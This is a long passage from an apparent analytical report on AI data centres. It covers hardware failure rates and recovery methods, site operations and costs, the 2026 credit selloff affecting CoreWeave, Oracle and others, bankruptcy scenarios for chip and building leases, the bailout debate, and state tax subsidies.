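| OPT-175B | 992 | 14 hours | 14,000 |
| Meta, 1,024-GPU job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,000 |
| Lablup's cluster in Korea, 2025 | 504 | 78 hours | 39,000 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Meta's later job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Meta's figure for its largest jobs | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

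The companies do not all count the same events. Lablup lists every recorded failure on the cluster, while Meta's training logs list only unexpected stops of one job. Counting differences alone cannot explain a tenfold range, though. The last two rows also show that failure rates per chip can mislead. If the per-GPU rate from the 32,000-GPU job held, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes, not every 18. A cluster of that size spans several buildings and needs more network layers, which may account for part of the difference.

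In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) compared two chip generations on one site, Delta at the University of Illinois. They studied 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours. They extracted serious errors from the system logs, merged repeated messages and matched the errors to the jobs that failed.

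H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, with one every 89,000 hours per GPU compared with one every 283,000. Most of that gap comes from size, since the H100 has 96 gigabytes of memory and the A100 has 40. Per gigabyte, the time between errors was only 24% shorter. Other parts of the H100 were much more reliable. Errors in the GPU's built-in control processor fell from 3,857 on the A100s to three on the H100s, and errors in the links between GPUs fell from 1,922 to none. Counting all serious errors, an A100 server ran for 154 hours between errors and an H100 server for 292.

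The memory result is based on 34 errors for the A100s and 24 for the H100s, which were new. The H100s also share a module with an Nvidia processor, so ordinary H100 servers may behave differently. About 60% of the A100 errors were memory-management errors, which a user's own program can cause. The study is therefore better evidence of which parts improved than of how often a training job would stop.

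Google measures goodput, the share of training throughput that produces real progress after errors and recoveries. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) reports 93% goodput for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre. Gemini 1.0, trained on fewer chips, reached 97%. Both figures come from Google, but the fall is consistent with failures becoming more frequent as chips are added.

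### Spares and partial restarts

A job that loses a server can resume quickly if a spare is waiting. Lablup's cluster had 60 servers for training and three spares. The team behind *LLM360 K2* (2025), an open model, also trained on 60 servers but kept four spares, and had hardware trouble almost every week. Spares earn nothing while they wait, but large systems may need many of them. Cui and colleagues used Delta's measured downtime to simulate larger systems and found they would need 5% extra capacity to keep jobs running 99.9% of the time, which would cost more than $1 million a month in their example. If each server were available 99.9% of the time, up from about 99.4%, the spare capacity needed would fall by a factor of 2.5.

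Google's TPU clusters use optical switches to replace failed chips with spares. A full Ironwood system, from 2025, has 9,216 TPUs in 144 blocks of 64, which the switches can join in any combination. Four jobs of 2,048 chips use 128 blocks, leaving 16 to replace any that fail. Without the switches, each job would need 512 particular host computers to work at once. Even if every host were up 99.9% of the time, all 512 would be up together only about 60% of the time.

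At 100,000 chips, restarts become as much of a problem as failures. Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart took Meta up to ten minutes. Finding replacement GPUs could take five minutes if the company had no spares on standby. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step afterwards could take several minutes, compared with the usual 20 seconds. If a failure occurred every 18 minutes and each restart took ten, the cluster would train for 8 minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time, not counting the time spent repeating work done since the last checkpoint.

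Meta's solution is to split the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training with less data per step. The returning group fetches the current model directly from a healthy group, then contributes gradients of zero for one step so that all the copies match again. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this method cut the stall from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

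Meta ran the large test only once, because of the cost, and checked the effect on model quality with just 256 GPUs. The gain also depends on failures coming every 18 minutes. If they came every 50 minutes, full restarts of ten minutes would already leave 80% of the time for training.

Faster checkpointing doesn't always save much money. *Checkmate* (2025) describes a system that copies gradients as they cross the network and uses them to rebuild the model on ordinary computers. For a job the size of Llama 3, the paper estimates that ordinary checkpoints and failures waste more than 300,000 GPU-hours, or $3.3 million. The system would reduce the waste to 4,367 GPU-hours and save $2.6 million after the cost of the extra computers. Those figures value a GPU-hour at about $11. At about $2.75, the rental price of an H100 in autumn 2026, the saving would shrink to less than $200,000.

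No single recovery method works best in every case. *FailBench* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) tested eight of them in 142 combinations of methods, training designs and failures. In one design, saving to disk slowed training least, by 0.5%, while keeping a second copy in memory restored the job fastest, in about 17 milliseconds. The test cluster had only eight older GPUs, so the times are a poor guide to how a frontier system would perform.

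### The daily work

Most of the routine work is finding bad machines before they disrupt a job. Meta checks every server in its research clusters, which have 24,000 A100s, every five minutes, according to Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*. The checks cover GPU errors, network links, storage and system services. The system removes a server with a serious fault at once and restarts its jobs elsewhere, but waits until the job ends if the fault is minor. A few bad servers cause much of the trouble. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job.

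At Google, according to Wen and colleagues, the monitoring system takes the machine offline, and tests run for many hours. Software then suggests which part is at fault. A technician reseats or replaces that part, and the machine goes back for testing. If several rounds of this fail, expert technicians take over. Google's newest diagnostic model, which had run for six months across more than 50 clusters, cut downtime by 18.3% on GPU machines and 16.1% on TPUs. It also cut the time spent checking new machines by about a quarter.

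A repair can take much longer than the fault itself lasts. On Delta, one memory error kept a server out of use for 19 hours, while another kept one out for two minutes. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month on its AI clusters, with many cases going back to the vendor. An operator that relies on the vendor needs its own spare parts or servers to cover the wait.

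Planned maintenance also interrupts training jobs. New hardware needs frequent firmware and driver updates, bug fixes and security patches. When Meta trained Llama 3, automated upgrades stopped training about once a day. Liquid-cooled machines, which include all of Google's training TPUs since 2018, also need technicians to check for leaks, maintain the pumps and keep the coolant clean.

New clusters take the most effort. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that the availability of a newly installed system rose from 86.3% in the first month to 98.3% in the last as its operators automated fault handling. The system's longest run without a failure grew from 24 hours to 80. Some of the improvement probably came from removing faulty machines.

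### Who does the work

Hyperscalers write much of the software that keeps their training clusters running and have their own staff to run it. During the 54 days covered by the Llama 3 log, automation handled all but three interruptions without significant human help. Google designs both its chips and the system that diagnoses them, so it can build fixes into the chips. Its Ironwood chip, for example, has circuits that test it for wrong results.

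A neocloud repairs the servers it rents out, while its customer usually manages the training job. Unreliable machines still take up the customer's staff time, so SemiAnalysis's cost calculator adds the cost of debugging and downtime to the rental price. Service agreements can credit the customer for lost hours. Without such a clause, a customer on a take-or-pay contract pays for the hours its GPUs spend waiting for one another.

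When a hired operator runs the cluster, as at Abilene and at Anthropic's partner-run sites, the work is split between companies. Under a triple-net lease, the landlord's staff may also do maintenance that the tenant pays for.

Shared responsibility can make a cluster's faults awkward to diagnose. On Lablup's Korean cluster, the telecoms company SKT, the AI developer Upstage, Lablup itself, Nvidia's Korean arm and the storage company VAST Data all worked from one set of monitoring data. They found a storage bottleneck that appeared only when 60 servers ran together, not in tests on two to four. Lablup doubts that any one of the five could have diagnosed it alone.

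Lablup also tested a system that restarted failed jobs automatically, typically after 11 minutes. A third of its 12 series of restart attempts eventually succeeded, compared with 12.5% of manual recoveries. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic restarts and 3.3 hours without. The sample is small, and repeated restarts did not help when the underlying fault remained.

University centres have their own site engineers, but researchers often do more themselves. On Delta, engineers watch for errors, take servers out of use, restart them and replace GPUs that keep failing. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes how a Barcelona team trained language models on a new cluster and had to resubmit the job by hand after each failure. Once the centre opened the machine to other users, every restart also had to wait in the queue for enough free servers. A company with a cluster to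 itself can avoid that wait by keeping spare servers.

### What it costs

Running costs are a small part of the total cost of a data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that, as of May 2026, a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. With the upfront cost spread over time, Epoch AI estimates the total at $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion for the whole gigawatt. Operating expenses are about 11% of that total, and servers are 60%. These figures come from a simplified model, and real sites will differ.

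Electricity probably accounts for more than half of operating expenses. At an assumed six cents per kilowatt-hour, using a gigawatt all year costs about $526 million, before cooling. That leaves less than $400 million, under 5% of the total yearly cost, for everything else, including staff and repairs.

The site costs $8.5 billion a year, so each percentage point of lost machine time costs $85 million. Young's rule implies that a cluster of 100,000 chips loses a quarter of its time. If the whole site lost that share, it would waste about $2.1 billion a year, more than twice its operating expenses. Keeping 5% more servers as spares would add roughly 3% to the total cost, about $255 million a year, and would break even if it recovered three percentage points of lost time.

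## What happens to the machines if the money runs short?

Running a data centre costs much less than building one, so a shortage of money mainly threatens unfinished sites. The owner of a finished site can cover its operating costs from a small part of the rent. A developer with a half-built site has to keep raising money, which became much more expensive for some developers in autumn 2026.

### The autumn selloff

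Investors began selling AI companies' bonds as well as their shares in October because they doubted the data centres would pay off soon enough to justify the borrowing. On December 2, CNA carried a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds due between 2029 and 2033. The table shows how far credit spreads rose over three months.

| Borrower | Median rise in spread (basis points) |
| --- | --- |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
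| All major cloud companies, including Oracle | 18 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Data centre projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds | 557 |

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which have no claim on particular chips or contracts, yielded about 17.5% by then. A fall in price raises the cost of a company's next loan but doesn't change the interest on bonds it has already sold. An extra 118 basis points adds $11.8 million a year to the interest on each new $1 billion borrowed.

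The companies at the top of the table can repay lenders from businesses that already earn money, but most data centre projects will earn nothing until a building opens. Oracle has a large existing business, but its debts are far higher than the cash it generates. S&P cut its rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, on July 9 (Wisconsin Watch, 2026). Another cut would force funds that are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt to sell Oracle's. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracts, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. If OpenAI collapsed, Oracle would struggle to fill that capacity, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use theirs for their own work.

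For a single project, the tenant's credit matters most. Spreads rose by 61 basis points on bonds for a site that Amazon leases and by 290 on bonds for Galaxy's Helios campus, which CoreWeave leases. Morgan Stanley found the same pattern before the worst of the selloff, according to 董's article *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The bank tracked 20 high-yield bonds worth $45.6 billion, each tied to one project. The seven with CoreWeave as a tenant, worth $14.1 billion, had an average spread of about 400 basis points, compared with 195 where Google backed the lease and 150 where Amazon was the tenant.

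Construction risk explains part of that difference. The CoreWeave-leased project closest to completion, due on October 31, had a spread of 218 basis points, compared with 559 for Helios, which is due in 2028.

Prices for credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default, ranked the companies in a similar order. In mid-October a year's cover for $100 of debt cost a record $2.88 for Oracle, $4.24 for SoftBank and more than $10 for CoreWeave, according to 观察者网's *AI还在疯狂烧钱，华尔街开始担心* (2026). Analysts estimate the chance of default from such prices:

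Yearly chance of default ≈ yearly price of cover ÷ share of the debt that lenders would lose

董 gives a price of $11.17 a year to insure $100 of CoreWeave's debt against default, and a 63% chance of default within five years. If lenders lost 60% of their money in a default, a common assumption, that price would imply an 18.6% chance of default each year, or about 64% over five years. But lenders with a claim on CoreWeave's chips are repaid first, so its unsecured lenders might lose more. If they lost 90%, the same price would imply a 48% chance over five years. The true chance is probably lower still, because sellers of this insurance also charge extra for taking the risk.

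CoreWeave owes nearly $50 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $2.58 billion, net interest costs of $640 million and a net loss of $626 million, so interest accounts for roughly the whole loss. Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff that its contracts, worth about $104 billion, were enough to support the debt, but that is true only if the customers pay and CoreWeave finishes its sites.

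CoreWeave plans to avoid new unsecured borrowing at these yields through 2027, but it can still borrow against Nvidia chips and expects its next such loan to cost 7–7.5%. Borrowing this way keeps construction going but leaves unsecured lenders with a claim on less of the company.

Some borrowers have chosen to raise less. Blackstone's data centre company QTS sought about $800 million in November and raised about $300 million, according to The Business Times' *Blackstone’s QTS is cutting AI debt sale by more than half*. Some investors wanted a higher interest rate, and others already held a lot of QTS debt. Blackstone refused to pay much more because the higher rate could have become the benchmark for its other borrowers. QTS had meant to use the money to replace a bank loan that can stay in place, so the smaller sale did not leave a building without funds. Another Blackstone company was planning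 to raise about $720 million against data centres that Amazon leases, according to RTTNews' *Blackstone Reportedly Plans $720 Mln CMBS For Amazon-Leased Data Center* (2026).

A strong tenant does not always make borrowing easy, because the developer still has to finish the building. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark, which is building a data centre for Meta, had to offer lenders large concessions in September.

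Late in November, S&P cut its rating on Edged Compute's secured bonds from BB+ to BB because delays in power transmission had pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028. A tenant may be entitled to lower rent, or to leave, if a site opens late, so a delayed project can lose even a tenant with plenty of money. 董's *警告“下调评级”数据中心，标普要给AI债务危机“火上浇油”* summarises an S&P report that counted 146 delayed or cancelled projects in the United States, about three quarters of them linked to local opposition.

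Banks have taken losses too. HSBC sold about $300 million of debt for Project Jupiter, a New Mexico data centre development, at roughly 85 cents on the dollar, according to Horowitz in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. That is a loss of about $45 million.

In August, before the selloff, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Broadcom's $63 billion deal for Anthropic, announced during the selloff, supports that view for developers with a strong guarantor. Evidence from CoreWeave and Edged suggests it holds less well for everyone else.

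### What a default would look like

No large AI financing appears to have defaulted yet, so the order of events has to be inferred from contracts and American bankruptcy law. If Anthropic could no longer pay all its bills, it could file for Chapter 11, the form of bankruptcy in which a company keeps operating while a court supervises its debts. The filing would stop most creditors from seizing its property. Anthropic could then keep each lease by making up missed payments, or reject it and return the asset. Until it decided, it would generally have to pay rent on buildings, and on equipment after the first 60 days.

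Rating analysts expect a bankrupt tenant to keep paying for the chips it needs, because an AI developer without compute has nothing to sell. Giving up the machines that serve its customers would end the business that creditors are trying to save. The argument is weaker for surplus chips. A developer whose customers had left would keep its cheapest and best machines and return the rest, at a time when other companies were probably returning theirs.

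A bankrupt tenant can reject a long building lease without owing all the remaining rent. American law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15% of the remaining lease, whichever is greater, up to three years' rent. If Anthropic went bankrupt and rejected its twenty-year lease in Kentucky, TeraWulf could therefore claim about three years of future rent, and unsecured creditors rarely recover their claims in full. The limit protects only the bankrupt tenant, so a solvent guarantor can owe more. This makes a guarantee from a company like Google especially valuable.

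If Anthropic stopped paying for the TPUs in the June deal, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The senior lenders, who are due to provide $30 billion, would be paid first from a sale, and Broadcom would cover what they were still owed, up to its $29 billion limit. The junior lenders, who are due to provide $4.5 billion, would get what was left. If the whole $34.5 billion were outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay the other $15 billion of senior debt and the junior lenders would get nothing. The junior lenders charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the senior debt.

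The buildings have separate lenders and a separate guarantor. At Lake Mariner in New York, TeraWulf owns the buildings, Fluidstack leases them and Anthropic leases from Fluidstack. If Fluidstack stopped paying, Google could either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment towards the debt. The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic* reports that Google backs lease payments at five such sites. The guarantee at Lake Mariner takes effect only when each lease begins, so lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction.

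A guarantor could itself get into financial trouble. Semafor's *Anthropic needs a co-signer* compares the arrangement to Ambac and MBIA, insurers that had lent their top credit ratings to more than $1 trillion of bonds before the 2008 crisis. When the insurers lost those ratings, so did the bonds they insured. Google is in a much stronger position. It could owe up to $44 billion if every lease it backs went into default, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*. Its parent, Alphabet, had $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, about six times as much, while Broadcom has less room to absorb such losses.

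Lenders that took back chips would need someone to rent or buy them. KBRA (2026) considers how easily another customer could use the chips, what switching would cost that customer, and how much demand there is outside the original contract. TPUs do worse than Nvidia GPUs on all three. Most AI software outside Google runs on Nvidia's programming tools, so a new customer may have to adapt its programs. Google designed TPUs for its own data centres and sells them in pods, groups of thousands of chips that work as one system. A pod would lose much of its usefulness if split into small lots, whereas many companies can use a single eight-GPU server.

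Google already uses millions of TPUs and would be the natural buyer for more. But if it were nearly the only buyer, it could insist on a low price. Nvidia's chips have many more possible customers, but in a slump they would compete with other used GPUs.

Because the chips and the building are financed separately, the chip lenders' collateral would be in someone else's building. The chips are worth most where power, cooling and networks are already connected, so lenders who wanted a good price would need the landlord's cooperation. A landlord facing an empty hall would want the racks to stay.

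### Who would keep the site running

A company in Chapter 11 normally keeps its managers and staff, and the court lets it pay ordinary running costs. The site's engineers would probably keep working, at least at first. For example, Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that now hosts CoreWeave's machines, filed in December 2022, kept operating its data centres and left bankruptcy in January 2024. Cyxtera, a data centre operator with many customers, filed in June 2023 and kept its sites open until Brookfield bought most of the business for $775 million.

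A data center owner can keep a hall open for months without rent, but it won't pay for a tenant's electricity for long. The bankrupt crypto lender Celsius, a customer of Core Scientific, refused to pay some of its electricity costs, and in January 2023 Core Scientific switched off about 37,000 Celsius machines.

Electricity would be the urgent problem at a large AI site as well. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $0.9 billion a year to operate, or about $75 million a month. Probably more than half of that is for power. If the tenant left, the landlord or its lenders would have to cover the operating costs or shut the machines down.

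Finding a new operator could be harder than paying one. KBRA's *AI Compute Infrastructure* treats whether the operator can be replaced and what rights of control the lenders have as separate credit questions. A replacement would need the old operator's maintenance records, spare parts and software access. A site in insolvency could probably keep serving models more easily than it could train new ones, because a small group of machines can answer users' requests, while a large training job needs thousands at once.

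The Compute Law Blog, an unsigned legal site, describes how a neocloud's missed rent leaves the building's owner unable to pay its own lenders. A neocloud with sites in several states could miss rent at all of them in the same month, and their landlords would then all be looking for new tenants at once.

### Fibre and chips

Telecoms companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Many failed after 2000, but their cables stayed in the ground. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Its network kept carrying traffic, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought a 61.5% stake in the company for $250 million. Later owners could put unused strands into service when demand caught up, and raise the capacity of old ones by replacing the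 equipment at each end.

Some parts of an AI data centre could also sit unused until funding returns. KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* argues that a well-located building with scarce power can stay valuable for decades. A chip's speed, however, is fixed when it is made.

If a pause left Abilene unused for five years and its $40 billion of chips lost 30% of their value each year, the chips would then be worth $6.7 billion. The $15 billion of buildings and other assets, written down over 25 years, would be worth $12 billion. The total would be about a third of the original $55 billion, mostly in the buildings and other assets.

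Owners would have a strong reason to avoid such a pause by renting the chips out cheaply. Plenty of customers still want compute in late 2026, whereas the telecoms companies had laid far more fibre than anyone could use. Low rents could help smaller companies and researchers, much as cheap fibre helped internet companies after 2002. But the benefit would last only as long as the chips were worth running, and a new buyer would have to pay for the next generation.

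### Should the government step in?

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for AI chips and let companies borrow a larger share of the chips' cost. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed.

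Friar was talking about help with new borrowing, not about rescuing a company that has already failed. Sacks's reply is a good argument against rescuing a single developer, but a weaker one if several fail together, because they share suppliers, landlords and guarantors. Horowitz, a conservative columnist, cites an International Monetary Fund count of fourteen deals since 2023 that combined about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt with $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments.

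Supporters of intervention argue that the United States must not fall behind China in AI, and a collapse could also hurt the insurers and banks that hold the debt. Both are reasons to keep the machines running and limit panic, but neither requires the government to protect shareholders. When one company fails, bankruptcy can already keep its machines running, though this would work less well if so many companies failed at once that nobody had the money to buy their sites.

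Opponents reply that expecting a rescue makes a crisis more likely. If lenders think taxpayers will cover their losses, they charge too little interest and lend to projects they would otherwise refuse, a problem economists call moral hazard. Horowitz warns that each commitment Washington makes now will make it harder to let investors lose money later. CoreWeave's bonds yielded 17.5% in autumn 2026, which suggests that investors did not expect a rescue of that company.

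The left makes the same objection. In October 2026 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters drafted a resolution under which Congress would refuse extra money or special regulatory help to companies and financial institutions brought close to collapse by AI losses, and would instead help the people harmed. They had not yet introduced it when Common Dreams reported on it in *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*. In November Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, called for "not one dollar more", Common Dreams reported in *Not One Dollar*. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that help has already begun. They call looser rules and faster permits a "covert bailout", citing mainly a bill the Senate passed in November. Faster permits would reduce the delays that S&P worries about, so the bill could help lenders.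 It would also help healthy projects, so "bailout" is a strong word for it.

At a private investor conference on October 21, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent disputed that AI investment was a serious danger to the financial system and objected to comparisons with the dot-com bubble, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekâ balonu tartışmasına ABD'den yanıt*. A month earlier he had refused to shield AI companies from legal responsibility for harm, as Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, but that is a separate question from whether the government would rescue them financially. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr takes the financial danger more seriously. President Trump has raised the idea of a federal stake in Nvidia, according to Horowitz, which would give the government a direct financial interest in a company with up to $118 billion of guarantees outstanding.

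## What do taxpayers and electricity customers contribute to private data centres?

The US government has refused to promise AI companies a bailout, but governments already support data centres through tax breaks. States waive sales tax on servers, cities and counties reduce property tax, and federal law lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately. Electricity customers can also pay for power plants and lines that a data centre needs. Nobody has a full total, partly because at least 14 states do not publish what their tax breaks cost.

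### State and local tax breaks

Forty states subsidise data centres, most often by exempting their equipment from sales tax, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). Ten of them each lose more than $100 million a year. The table uses the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) and figures from Bloomberg Government.

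| State | Latest yearly cost | Earlier figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia | $1.94 billion (fiscal 2025) | $1.29 billion (fiscal 2024) |
| Texas | More than $1 billion (fiscal 2025) | $130 million (the state's forecast) |
| Georgia | $474 million (fiscal 2025) | $10 million (2020) |
| Illinois | $370 million (after four years) | $10 million (at the start) |

Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres saved companies nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, just under 6% of the $33.2 billion they spent on exempt equipment and software. The operators reported these figures themselves, and the state did not check them. Other accounts put the saving for that year at $1.6 billion, probably because they leave out the local share of the tax. Five companies received 82% of the benefit, according to The Commonwealth Institute, an advocacy group citing the state's audit commission.

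Virginia's exemption also covers replacement equipment. A company that buys new servers every five years avoids the tax each time, so the exemption costs the state more when chips lose their value faster.

Georgia's $474 million covers only its data centre exemption. A separate rule exempts computer purchases above $15 million by certain kinds of company, according to a fiscal note from the Georgia General Assembly. News From The States reports that Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies and opposes these ones, puts Georgia's yearly loss at $1 billion or more. That estimate is probably higher because it counts both exemptions.

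The National Taxpayers Union (2026) denies that these exemptions are subsidies. It argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax and should treat servers the same way. The usual reason for such exemptions is that taxing both a machine and what it produces charges customers twice. Diorio, who speaks for an industry coalition, similarly compared data centres with manufacturers in The Texas Tribune (2026). The argument is sound as tax theory, but Virginia and Georgia exempt only companies that promise a minimum investment and number of jobs, so a smaller company pays tax on the same server. Because those states are paying for investment, it is fair to ask what they get in return.

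Taxpayers and electricity customers get few permanent jobs in return. Illinois requires a data centre to create 20 jobs to qualify for its tax break, and 22 of the 27 that received it created exactly 20, according to The Bond Buyer.

At least 25 states considered bills to restrict or repeal these tax breaks in 2026. Eight of them passed one, and only Maine repealed all of its subsidies. Virginia kept its exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity, which it expects to raise $1.2 billion over two years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). That is about $600 million a year, or about a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. A site drawing one gigawatt all year would pay about $96 million in the new tax.

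Property tax breaks vary from deal to deal. Georgia's auditors describe a typical three-building complex near Atlanta, worth more than $2 billion, with a yearly property tax bill of $33.6 million. Local governments would waive $5.9 million of that, or about 18%. In Abilene, the city granted the Stargate site an 85% abatement.

### What first-year expensing is worth

A company normally deducts the cost of a server from its taxable profit over several years. Immediate expensing lets it deduct the whole cost in the first year. Public Law 119-21, signed on July 4, 2025, made this permanent for equipment acquired after January 19, 2025. The rule covers most business equipment, not just AI servers. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* cites the law in its case for ending these subsidies.

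The table shows how much tax a company taxed at 21% would save on $10 billion of servers under the standard five-year depreciation schedule, which spreads the deductions over six tax years. The last column discounts later savings at 7% a year.

| Tax year | Share of cost deducted | Tax saved | Value today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | $420 million | $420 million |
| 2 | 32% | $672 million | $628 million |
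| 3 | 19.2% | $403 million | $352 million |
| 4 | 11.52% | $242 million | $197 million |
| 5 | 11.52% | $242 million | $185 million |
| 6 | 5.76% | $121 million | $86 million |
| Total | 100% | $2.1 billion | $1.87 billion |

With immediate expensing, the company saves the full $2.1 billion in the first year. The total tax saved is the same either way, but in effect the Treasury lends the company $1.68 billion without interest, and the company repays it over the next five years. That loan is worth about $0.23 billion, or 2.3% of the price. It is worth more to a company that pays more to borrow, rising from $0.14 billion at a 4% discount rate to $0.31 billion at 10%.

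Virginia's sales tax exemption would save about $585 million on the same servers, or roughly $460 million net, since sales tax is deductible. That is about twice the value of federal expensing.

The deduction goes to whoever owns the equipment for tax purposes. A developer that leases its chips, as Anthropic often does, benefits only if the owner passes on the saving through lower rent. A company without taxable profits doesn't benefit until it has some.

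### Federal land, loans and shares

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Companies would lease the land and pay for construction. Land is a small part of the cost of a large data centre, so the main benefit to companies is probably that they could open sooner, because the sites already have power lines and a history of industrial use.

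The department has also lent money to power suppliers. In November 2025 it announced a $1 billion loan to Constellation, which is restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island and will sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. Cheap credit for Constellation makes Microsoft's power supply easier to finance. Each percentage point below the market rate would save Constellation $10 million a year while the full loan is outstanding.

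The government's best-known equity stake is the roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel that it agreed to take in August 2025. Unlike a tax break, a shareholding gives taxpayers a share of any gain as well as the risk of a loss. The Intel stake does not give them ownership of any data centre.

### Would companies have built anyway?

A tax break costs a state nothing if the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because there would have been no purchase to tax. If the company would have come anyway, the state loses the full amount. The result therefore depends on b, the share of investment that came because of the exemption:

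Net gain = b × other tax revenue from the investment − (1 − b) × sales tax waived

Virginia's tax department estimates that 90% of the data centre investment that received the state's tax exemption would not have been made there without it. The figure comes from a 2019 review by the state's audit commission, which pointed to growing competition between states. A later analysis by the commission put the share as high as 100%.

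Georgia's 2022 study used Virginia's estimate of 90%, when too few companies had claimed the exemption for the state to publish their data. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025) replaced it with an estimate of 30%, based on state records for 34 data centres and a national database of sites that were open, announced or under construction. Its statistical model allowed for the tax breaks that neighbouring states offer.

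The same two researchers applied this approach to Minnesota in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025). They found that the exemption accounted for 50% of construction in 2013 but only 24% in 2024, as other states copied it or loosened their own rules. Because the Georgia and Minnesota results share a method, they confirm each other less strongly than two independent studies would. A 2018 Upjohn Institute study of incentives across all industries similarly found that 75% to 98% of subsidised companies would have made the same choice without the money, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026).

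How companies choose sites helps explain why both sides of the debate over tax exemptions can find support. According to Justice and Shepherd, companies first rule out places with a high risk of natural disasters, then look at infrastructure, above all electricity, and usually consider subsidies only once they have a short list. An exemption is therefore unlikely to draw a data centre to a state with poor power supply, but it can decide between two similar neighbouring states. In 2009, North Carolina passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades when Apple seemed to prefer Virginia. Apple chose North Carolina, and Virginia then created its own exemption.

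Virginia's figures show how much depends on b. Its tax department estimates that investment from fiscal 2024 and 2025 will bring in $5.35 billion of other taxes over five years, while the exemption waived $3.23 billion. With those amounts, the formula gives these results:

| Share of investment due to the exemption | Net gain for state and local governments |
| --- | --- |
| 90% (Virginia's assumption) | $4.5 billion |
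| 50% | $1.1 billion |
| 30% (Georgia's estimate) | −$0.7 billion |
| 24% (Minnesota's estimate for 2024) | −$1.2 billion |

Virginia's exemption breaks even if about 38% of the exempted purchases would not have happened in the state without it. The department assumes 90% but reports a gain of only $1.25 billion, because it subtracts the whole exemption, including tax that Virginia would never have collected on that 90%. Its estimate is generous in other ways, because it counts every existing job as one that the exemption saved and leaves out local tax breaks.

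In Virginia, about two thirds of the extra revenue goes to local governments, mostly through property tax, while the state bears most of the lost sales tax. This affects comparisons with Georgia, whose study counts only state revenue. Georgia gave up $474.2 million in fiscal 2025 and gained $41.5 million. Even counting only the tax lost on purchases that would have happened anyway, the state was about $290 million worse off. Counties and cities may still have gained overall, since one complex can pay almost $28 million a year.

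The wider economic benefits of data centres are easy to overstate. Georgia's auditors first reported that data centres receiving the state's tax break had created 28,350 construction jobs, according to WABE's *Revised audit reveals Georgia data centers’ economic impact massively overstated* (2026). The corrected figure was 8,505, exactly 30% of the original, so the first version had credited the tax break with every construction job. A study for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce found $2.10 of tax revenue for each dollar waived, but it did not fully count the cost of modernising the grid.

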